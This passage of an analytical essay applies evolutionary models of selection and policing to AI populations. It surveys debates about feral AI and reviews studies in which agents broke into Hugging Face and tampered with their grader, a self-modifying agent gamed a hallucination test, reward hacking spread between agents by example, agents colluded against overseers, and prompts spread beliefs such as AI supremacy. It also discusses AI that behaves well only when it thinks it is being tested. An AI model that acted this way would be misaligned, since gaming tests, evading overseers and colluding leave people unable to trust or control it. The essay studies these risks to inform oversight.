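Pure leveling wouldn't be much use to a developer either. If a lottery decided which variants to copy, none could gain by sabotage or flattery, but the useful ones wouldn't spread any faster than the rest. A developer could combine leveling with selection by comparing whole teams on their joint output and copying every member of the best teams equally. Members of a team would have equal prospects, and the teams would still improve. Something similar worked for Wang and colleagues when they selected shared reward networks by the group's total score. However, a team can still gain by harming another team, and the developer has to copy a team's worst members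 along with its best.

### Domesticated or feral?

The debate over whether developers really control copying began with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection generally produces selfish behavior and may become a dominant force in AI development. Competition would weaken safety measures and determine which designs survived. Selfish AIs would also be more likely to take control away from people, which would leave more room for selfishness.

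The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that selection doesn't produce selfishness when intelligent breeders direct it. Dogs descend from wolves, but breeders don't let dogs that attack people reproduce. An article from Human Progress uses control over reproduction as the test of domestication, and classes house cats as only partly domesticated because most of them roam freely. Companies, regulators and customers all want obedient and helpful AI, so Boudry and Friederich expect breeding to make AI the opposite of selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

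Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, are more worried. Their April 2026 paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think some current techniques are moving from the first toward the second. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the most successful versions become parents of the next ones.

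In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which of these agents have descendants. He is right that this is still breeding under the definition both sides use.

### Many breeders and open weights

Anyone can download and modify a model with open weights, and its developer can't take the copies back. Müller and colleagues argue that when many users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to copy, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement or getting past filters, and attackers may select for skill at attacking.

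Boudry replies that selection by many independent developers is still a form of breeding. Thousands of people produced the breeds of dogs and the crops of medieval Europe by making their own choices, without a central program. Similar variety in developers' choices makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He adds that if criminals breed an AI for crime, the harm comes from their intentions and not from blind evolution.

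This is a good answer to the claim that open weights amount to natural selection in the wild, but it doesn't support the case for developers as repressors. Repression requires somebody who can stop a variant from gaining at others' expense, and nobody can do that when a thousand breeders each select for their own purposes. A variant that one company discards because it cheats can still spread among people who want one that cheats.

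### Control that mostly works

Müller and colleagues also doubt that control will last where it exists. Breeding sheep for wool and cows for milk didn't affect people's ability to control the animals. But breeding AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the April paper it helped produce.

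Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass every grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever. The comparison seems weak, because skill at programming and computer security gives an AI a way around its operators, which skill at chess doesn't. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave security tasks to about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. The agents turned a shared package registry into a message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of what they did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The incident shows that agents can get through a barrier that their developer was relying on, though it isn't an ecosystem scenario, because these agents weren't an evolving population.

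The strongest of the biological arguments is that barriers that work most of the time select strongly for whatever can get past them. Antibiotics that kill nearly all bacteria, for example, leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose developers delete 99 percent of the copies that a variant makes of itself without permission, but only 90 percent of the copies made by a stealthier variant. Ten times as many of the stealthier variant's copies survive, so its numbers grow tenfold relative to the other's in each round. Weaker control would select for stealth much less, since if developers deleted only 10 percent and 1 percent, the advantage would be 1.1 to one.

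But a relative advantage doesn't guarantee survival. If each variant makes five copies per round and then shuts down, the ordinary one leaves an average of 0.05 survivors and the stealthy one 0.5, so both soon die out. If each makes 20 copies, they leave 0.2 and 2, and the stealthy variant doubles every round. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if even the best evaders average less than one surviving copy each and die out before they evolve to evade better. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep "absolute and complete" central control of reproduction, which is already impossible for the many models with open weights.

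Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and that attempts to do so would breed hardier strains. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, the Hungarian institute's account cites the rabies virus as a very simple thing that evolved to manipulate mammals, and *Robot Evolution* likewise argues that evolving robots with only an animal's intelligence could do significant harm.

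### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a short version of his case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Müller and colleagues responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They say that breeding can go wrong even when people fully control it. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare but catastrophic failures. On how near the danger is, they cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. Because the worst outcome might be the collapse of society, they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures.

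In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology. He blames the principle for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power would have avoided. He isn't very worried about judging by outward behavior, since dog breeders did so for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Dog breeders had two advantages that AI developers may lack. A dog doesn't know when a breeder is assessing it, so it can't behave well only for the assessment. Breeders could also tolerate a rare failure, because one vicious dog can do only limited harm before someone stops it.

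Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree about how close such agents are.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess whether an AI system

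- can copy itself or create new instances,
- passes on prompts, memories, tools or code,
- can vary these by rewriting, merging or fine-tuning,
- faces selection through rewards, benchmarks, sales or survival, and
- has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or the like.

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each variant's ancestry. Before releasing an agent, they could require, for example, that it be unable to rent computing power or deploy itself, carry a signature that the developer can revoke, and pass shutdown tests.

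The list would be useful to an inspector, because a system with all five properties could evolve even if nobody intended it to. But the proposal gives no numbers, such as a limit on copying. Revoking a signature also has no effect on someone who runs a downloaded model and ignores signatures.

### Selection for one trait moves others

Even if a developer's control is perfect, so that variants spread only if they meet the developer's standard, other behaviors can spread along with the ones the developer wanted.

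*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 20 agents. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same five-digit arithmetic problem and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt the model wrote by varying that of one of the five most profitable agents.

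In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, accuracy didn't matter, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. In a third set of groups, there were no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round.

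| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made accuracy collapse, even though nobody had selected against accuracy. Agents that wrote less reasoned less, so they made more mistakes. The changes under random replacement could be due to chance, but they went in the opposite direction, so rewriting the prompts doesn't explain the collapse.

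The agents never learned the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have been scheming. Boudry argues that a language model can't really deceive anyone, because once people are using it, its future doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He may be right about the motives of individual models. But a developer's choice of what to copy can make a population less honest even if its agents have no motives, just as it made this one less accurate.

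Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link they already knew about, between working at length and getting sums right. Developers could have predicted it too. Unknown links would be a bigger problem, and an experiment designed around a known link can't show how common unknown ones are.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Deception could spread more directly, if it improves a variant's evaluation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. That allocation is the AI's fitness, and Harris splits it into two parts:

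f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is what an AI earns through real capability and f_D is what it earns by deceiving its evaluators. Suppose an AI can earn at most 80 points for capability and 20 for deception. Only an AI with the maximum of both reaches 100. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest value any AI can reach, so the population ends up as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

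The proof requires that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy that will only ever copy itself. Without such copies, fitness can even decline. The model also treats capability and deception as independent.

Boudry thinks that deception lowers an AI's fitness in practice, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. In Harris's terms, f_D would then be negative. That is plausible for deception that companies detect, but f_D would still be positive for the rest, so retraining might leave the kinds that are hardest to find.

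Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though Harris concedes that AIs could still exploit the criteria. The charge for tokens was objective, yet it produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Similarly, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use (claiming to have used a tool it never ran) by removing the markers that the test relied on. Selection favored this agent even though people controlled which agents reproduced.

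*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which cites that case, analyzes what happens when a population improves quickly toward a wrong target. In its model, each member takes one of two actions, and a changing environment rewards one or the other. After a change, the population does best if 60 percent of its members take the first action, but most members start out doing so only 40 percent of the time. The paper measures failure by the growth that the population loses by behaving wrongly. With natural selection alone, this loss takes about 145 generations to fall to 1 percent of its initial value. It takes 22 generations if members also learn and pass on what they have learned, about six if they also test one new version of themselves in each generation, and about four if they test ten.

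If the evaluator wrongly aims for 50 percent, members that learn and search will reach that target as fast as they would the right one, and trying more versions will get them there sooner. The evaluator's measure will still indicate success.

The population can recover if some members already behave correctly and reproduction depends on real results rather than the evaluator's judgment. By Lo and Zhao's formula, the loss then shrinks in the long run by about 4 percent per generation, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 114 generations. If the evaluator makes a smaller mistake and aims for 55 percent, the same reduction takes about 450 generations because the correct members have less of an advantage. This slow correction doesn't happen if a developer lets the evaluator decide everything.

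### Rewarding the good of the collective

An evaluator that measures exactly what its developer wants is no help if the developer wants the wrong thing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry that nothing in AI's development would favor a desire to dominate. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which tends to make AI submissive or sycophantic. It warns instead that chatbots will agree with people whose beliefs are unrealistic or whose emotions are unhealthy. It reports that some people have become paranoid or psychotic, or have killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged them.

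Only the fourth step fails here. The developer is in control, and the chatbot does what its users reward. But what pleases a user in conversation can differ from what is good for them, and it may be even worse for other people.

Developers may also reward good conduct only some of the time. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, all copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule, and only copies that make the rewarded choice reproduce. Suppose completing the task is rewarded in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in 20 percent. If every copy always completes the task, the lineage disappears the first time following the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies complete the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy makes the rewarded choice only 68 percent of the time.

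Agents in this model end up following a rule about as often as developers reward them for it. They always follow it only if developers never reward breaking it. The exact proportions depend on the assumption that copies making the wrong choice leave no descendants, which is harsher than most real selection.

Later training can also undo good conduct. Brennan and colleagues find that if agents move to a setting that rewards only finished tasks, every round pushes them back toward ignoring the rule. Agents with more experience of the rule take longer to change, but this experience protects agents with limited memory less well. If a company's safety team rewards honesty and its product team rewards finished work, its model may therefore end up with whichever behavior the last stage of training favored.

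### Developers in competition with each other

Developers also have their own interests, like the guards who kept extra cows. If a company delays a release for three months to test for rare failures, it bears the whole delay, while its rivals and the public share most of the benefit. The company may therefore skip the testing, for the same reason the herders didn't dig their ditch.

Boudry believes that competition has mostly helped so far. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that newer models do better on alignment tests. But Lo and Zhao's reasoning implies that scores would rise whether or not the tests were accurate.

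Hendrycks thought unprecedented global coordination could keep competition from taking over. Suppose AI companies agreed to cap their models' capabilities, and a company could exceed the cap only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

Such a limit would work for developers roughly as a limit of ten cows works for herders. In Frank's terms, it blocks a harmful act but doesn't level anyone's prospects, because companies below the limit would still compete for customers. Like any grazing rule, it also needs someone who can detect and stop violations.

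Herders limited to ten cows each might buy bigger cows. If the limit on AI companies relied on a single measure of capability, they could likewise keep competing by improving their models in ways the measure didn't capture.

An agreement might also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on in order to guard against cartels. A cartel's members have repressed competition among themselves, and they can do very well at their customers' expense. Frank's models leave out this danger because they count only the members' success, so a cartel and a safety agreement can look the same in them. The difference lies in how the agreement affects everybody else. A limit that stops companies from releasing dangerous AI models protects the public, but if it also keeps prices high or shuts out new companies, it is partly a cartel.

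### AI on the breeder's side

AI systems play a growing part in designing the next generation of AI, as Harris points out, and some also test the results, whereas a host selects which microbes to pass on without their help. Lo and Zhao give the example of AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the new versions.

Harris's model assumes that AIs design their successors and people alone decide which successors get resources. If an AI writes some of the tests that its successor has to pass, it also influences that decision. Its blind spots could then become blind spots in the tests, and Lo and Zhao warn that errors of this kind may persist across generations.

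Human supervisors could still catch such errors if they check real results as well as the reports they receive. When one AI rates another, people would have to rate a sample of the same work to find out whether the ratings are accurate.

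## Which assumptions of the models fail for AI populations

Whether people or AI systems do the breeding, Frank's models apply only to populations that resemble the ones he wrote them for. AI populations fit some of the models' assumptions better than any animal population does, but they fit others so badly that a term in the equations has no clear counterpart.

### Are AI systems Darwinian individuals?

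Natural selection requires individuals that differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, calls anything with these properties a Darwinian individual. Current language models mostly do not meet this definition. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes them as having "persistence without descent", because a developer retrains a model, keeps the improvements and continues with the same system. This resembles Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives.

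In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as lineages exchange traits, as changes come in large, designed steps, and as someone with foresight does the selecting, all of which happen in AI development.

But an outsider can supply the missing properties. Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, that lived together in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours, researchers picked 30 of the communities, started two new ones from each with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the other 30. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green cells took over. When they picked the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains were still there after 35 rounds.

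The bacteria did not tend to form balanced communities on their own. The researchers turned the communities into units of selection just by choosing which ones reproduced, and a developer who copied whole teams of agents would do the same. Rainey predicts that bacteria under such selection would eventually evolve ways to hold their communities together without help. Until someone demonstrates this, it seems safer to assume the effect lasts only as long as the selection.

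If AI systems began to replicate on their own, as in the ecosystem scenario, they would be full Darwinian individuals. Rainey expects that their interests could then diverge from people's, and that keeping the two aligned would require policing, sanctions or partner choice, as it does in partnerships between species.

### Members that are hard to count

Frank's models depend heavily on the number of group members, N. Among strangers, relatedness is 1/N, and N also limits how much one competitor can take. Herders are easy to count, but researchers disagree about what one AI individual is. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes proposals that identify the individual with the running instance, the model, or the persona the model presents. It also cites work by Douglas and colleagues in which changing the description of an AI's identity changed how it behaved.

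That debate is mainly about welfare, but the answer also changes what Frank's model predicts. Suppose ten instances compete for a shared budget of computing time, and selection acts on variants. If each instance runs a different, unrelated variant, relatedness is 0.1 and competitiveness settles at 0.9. If five run one variant and five run another, relatedness is 0.5 and competitiveness settles at 0.5, as in a group of two unrelated members. If all ten run the same variant, relatedness is 1 and competition disappears.

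Frank's ostracism model also assumes that members last for more than one period, because expelling selfish members brings a benefit only later. An AI instance that shuts down when its task ends has no later period, so this kind of policing can never spread among such instances. A sanction on AI systems therefore has to apply to something that outlasts the task, such as a variant or a memory file.

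### Perfect copies and large steps

Identical instances are the point at which AI fits the theory best. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025), the change in a population's average trait has two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative success, which averages 1. The covariance measures sorting, the change due to bearers of some trait values leaving more copies than others. The last term measures changes in the trait itself between generations.

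Suppose half of all instances run a variant that takes computing time from its teammates in 80 percent of tasks, and the other half run one that does so in 40 percent. If the developer then runs three times as many copies of the less greedy variant as of the other, the average falls from 60 to 50 percent, although neither variant has changed. If every instance runs the greedier variant, the average stays at 80 percent whichever instances the developer copies, even if some get far more done than others. Competition among identical instances can still waste resources, but choosing which ones to copy can't produce a greedier variant.

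Animal bodies only approximate this, because their cells mutate, whereas a developer can simply check that two files are the same.

The assumption that traits change in small steps holds less well for AI populations. Frank's equilibria are stable against rare members that differ slightly from the rest, but developers can change many traits at once, in every copy. They can introduce two traits that are useful only together, and they can improve policing without waiting many generations for the right mutation. But an equilibrium that withstands small deviations may not survive a new version that differs from the last in many ways.

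### Training one set of weights

Developers produce most of a model's behavior by training rather than by selecting among variants. Gradient training adjusts a single set of weights in whatever direction improves performance. Frank shows that this has the same mathematical form as natural selection in a population whose members are nearly alike. Some methods combine the two by training several agents separately and occasionally replacing a weak one with a copy of a strong one.

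Instances with the same weights can still learn to compete with one another, which matters for repression. Suppose ten such instances graze cows on a shared pasture, and the training algorithm rewards each for its own milk while treating the behavior of the other nine as fixed. Each instance then gains and loses as much by competing as one of ten strangers would, so competitiveness settles at 0.9. Because they share weights, all ten learn this level of competitiveness, and each ends up with a tenth of what it could have had.

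Clones under natural selection would not compete at all, because a greedy clone has greedy neighbors. A training algorithm that holds the neighbors' behavior fixed ignores this correlation, so sharing weights is not enough to make AI instances cooperate. The developer has to choose a reward that makes them cooperate. A team reward would reduce competitiveness to zero.

### Interests that do not track copying

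Self-interest is easier to define in biology than in economics. Frank points out that traits that led to less reproduction have disappeared, so an organism's interest is in effect its own propagation. Economists have to make assumptions about what people want, and AI researchers similarly have to make assumptions about what AI systems want.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training doesn't determine a model's motives. Training strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to rewarded behavior, and different motives can lead to the same behavior. Take a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that rates its work. It could score as high as possible because it wants reward, because it wants influence after its release to pursue some long-term goal, or because it has a collection of habits, each suited to one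 kind of task. An agent with the motive its developer intended may score slightly lower than any of these, because an agent that follows its instructions will sometimes fail a test that is itself wrong.

In practice, training doesn't bring models to the highest possible score, and much of what they learned from human text remains. Their goals may therefore not match either what gets them copied or what earns them reward.

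If every member of a group is copied equally often, a member that wants more copies of itself has no reason to compete. But an AI with another goal, such as spreading a political view, could still gain by taking its teammates' computing time. Equal copying would also protect such an AI from selection within its group.

The mismatch can also be favorable. *The Selfish Machine* points out that a "selfish" replicator need not produce a selfish individual. For example, a gene that makes dogs docile spreads because breeders like docile dogs, but it doesn't make the dogs more selfish.

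Cooperation doesn't depend on reproduction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that were not competing to reproduce still worked together against their overseers' wishes. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

### Cheating that spreads by example

In Frank's equations, a trait becomes more common only when its bearers leave more offspring, so whoever controls reproduction controls the trait's spread. But AI agents also read one another's work, which may spread a trait without reproduction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far cheating can spread this way in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

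Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. Agents cheated by making the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In others, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest work of six neighbors but no labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

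| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A network with at least one cheating neighbor | 44% |
| A network with no cheating neighbor | 2% |

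The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The 94 percent comes from teams that wrote their own records, so it may partly reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. But planting a single accepted cheat gave much the same result, raising cheating from 44 to 96 percent in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent in the older gpt-4.1.

All of this happened while the weights stayed fixed and no agent reproduced. A developer who refused to copy cheating variants would gain little here, because the same variant rarely cheated when its agents worked alone and nearly always cheated when they worked in teams.

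Rejecting cheats did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. When an automatic check supplied the labels, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Rejection is policing in Frank's terms, because it takes away what the agent would have gained by cheating, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat. Policing in honeybees doesn't have this problem, because workers don't learn to lay from an egg that another worker has eaten.

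When a teammate's cheat is accepted, agents seem to treat the acceptance as permission, in addition to following the example. Among agents that saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Agents that copied a cheat often gave the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as their reason.

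Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat and the cheat had no label, 20 percent cheated. When the same warning came after the record had accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated. In the networks, cheating reached 30 percent within four rounds when the honest agents said nothing, and 12 percent when they posted warnings.

The habit of cheating weakened when the context ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated. These experiments therefore show that cheating can spread very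 fast by example, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

Susceptibility to bad examples also differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Developers could select for this resistance, or select against it by mistake. A simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, which Frank recounts, shows how. Each member inherited a string of 20 bits, and only one string in about a million was useful. Members could flip their bits at random for a while, and those that found the useful string left more copies of the string they had inherited. They didn't pass on what they had learned, but selection still moved the population toward strings from which success was easy to learn. In the same way, if developers copy the variants whose instances score highest in teams, and accepted cheats raise those scores, they may select for variants that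 learn cheats quickly.

### When ideas are the ones that reproduce

In some groups of agents, the best candidate for a Darwinian individual may be a piece of text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. They used a language model to rewrite a pool of prompts over many generations, keeping those that spread best. They then put a successful prompt into one of six agents working on a coding project. That agent could only send messages, but others that adopted the idea often wrote it into their memory files, where it remained after their contexts were wiped.

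The ideas ranged from mostly harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales, to harmful ones, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. The harmful ones generally spread less. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Few ideas spread beyond a second agent when the first agent could reach only one other. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune, so Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited for now.

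These texts are like the parasites that led Frank back to social evolution. A parasite that can move to a new host gains less from keeping the old one healthy, and equal prospects for the hosts do not restrain it. Even if a developer gives every agent the same reward and copies them all equally, a text can still spread by persuading them. Repression would have to act on the text itself, for example by controlling what agents may write into shared memory.

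### Members that foresee selection

The members in Frank's models have no foresight. Honeybee workers took many generations to evolve restraint, but an AI that understands a rule and believes that someone will enforce it can start to comply at once. To that extent, policing should work faster on AI than on bees.

But such an AI is deterred by the enforcement it expects, which may differ from the enforcement that exists. Suppose a developer discards every variant that cheats in any of 20 tests. A variant that cheats a tenth of the time, in tests and in use, has about a 12 percent chance of surviving. A variant that cheats only when it believes nobody is testing it, and mistakes one test in 200 for real use, has a 90 percent chance. The tests therefore favor the variant that is better at recognizing them. Müller and colleagues warn that breeders can judge only outward behavior.

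Developers can set traps to test an AI's motives, but a trap detects only some of them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a test in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence after its release will refuse, and so will a harmless model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own goals might change them without any selection, for better or worse, and Frank's equations don't account for that.

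### Who benefits from the group's success

When Frank's herders protect their pasture, the extra milk feeds their own offspring. An AI team's output goes to its users and owners, and the team's variants benefit only if the developer responds by making more copies of them.

A small change to Frank's equation shows how much depends on this. Let s be the fraction of any loss of output that affects how often the developer copies the members. Fitness is then

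w = (z / z̄) × (1 − s z̄)

and competitiveness settles at (1 − r)/s, as long as that is no more than 1. For ten instances split evenly between two variants, relatedness is 0.5, so competitiveness is 0.5 when the loss counts in full. If only half of it counts, competitiveness rises to 1 and the team produces nothing, even though the developer goes on copying its members. A developer could easily end up there by choosing variants partly for their individual benchmark scores. If s is zero, the group's output gives members no reason to restrain themselves, and equal shares leave them with nothing to align around, like the heirs with a fixed inheritance.

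Developers can fix this by copying teams according to their joint results, as Wang and colleagues did with reward networks. It is harder to ensure that people are among the members who benefit. Rainey imagines businesses whose routines and decisions are stored in AI systems that can be copied to new places, where they recruit new staff. Competition would favor the businesses that copied themselves most reliably, and those businesses would tend to keep the people who complied with the AI's routines.

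That is speculation, as Rainey acknowledges, but it has a precedent. The complex cell began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now supplies energy. Mitochondria have shared in the partnership's great success, but they don't control the cell. Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect that people would keep control of a combined human and AI enterprise just because they started it.

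| Assumption | Does it hold for AI? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Members are countable and lasting | Unclear, and many instances are short-lived | Relatedness depends on what counts as a member, and sanctions need a lasting target |
| Members inherit their traits | Yes, almost perfectly when developers copy a variant | Sorting identical instances changes nothing heritable |
| Traits vary in small steps | No | Developers can escape poor arrangements at once, or upset good ones |
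| Change comes from sorting a population | Only partly, since training alters one set of weights | The choice of reward matters more than relatedness |
| A member's interest is its own propagation | Not reliably | Equal prospects may leave other reasons to do harm |
| Traits spread only from parent to offspring | No | Control over copying doesn't stop cheating that spreads by example |
| Members don't anticipate selection | Not reliably | Rules can deter at once, but good behavior may last only while an AI expects a test |
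| The group's success returns to its members | Only if developers arrange it | Otherwise members have less reason, or none, to protect the group's output |
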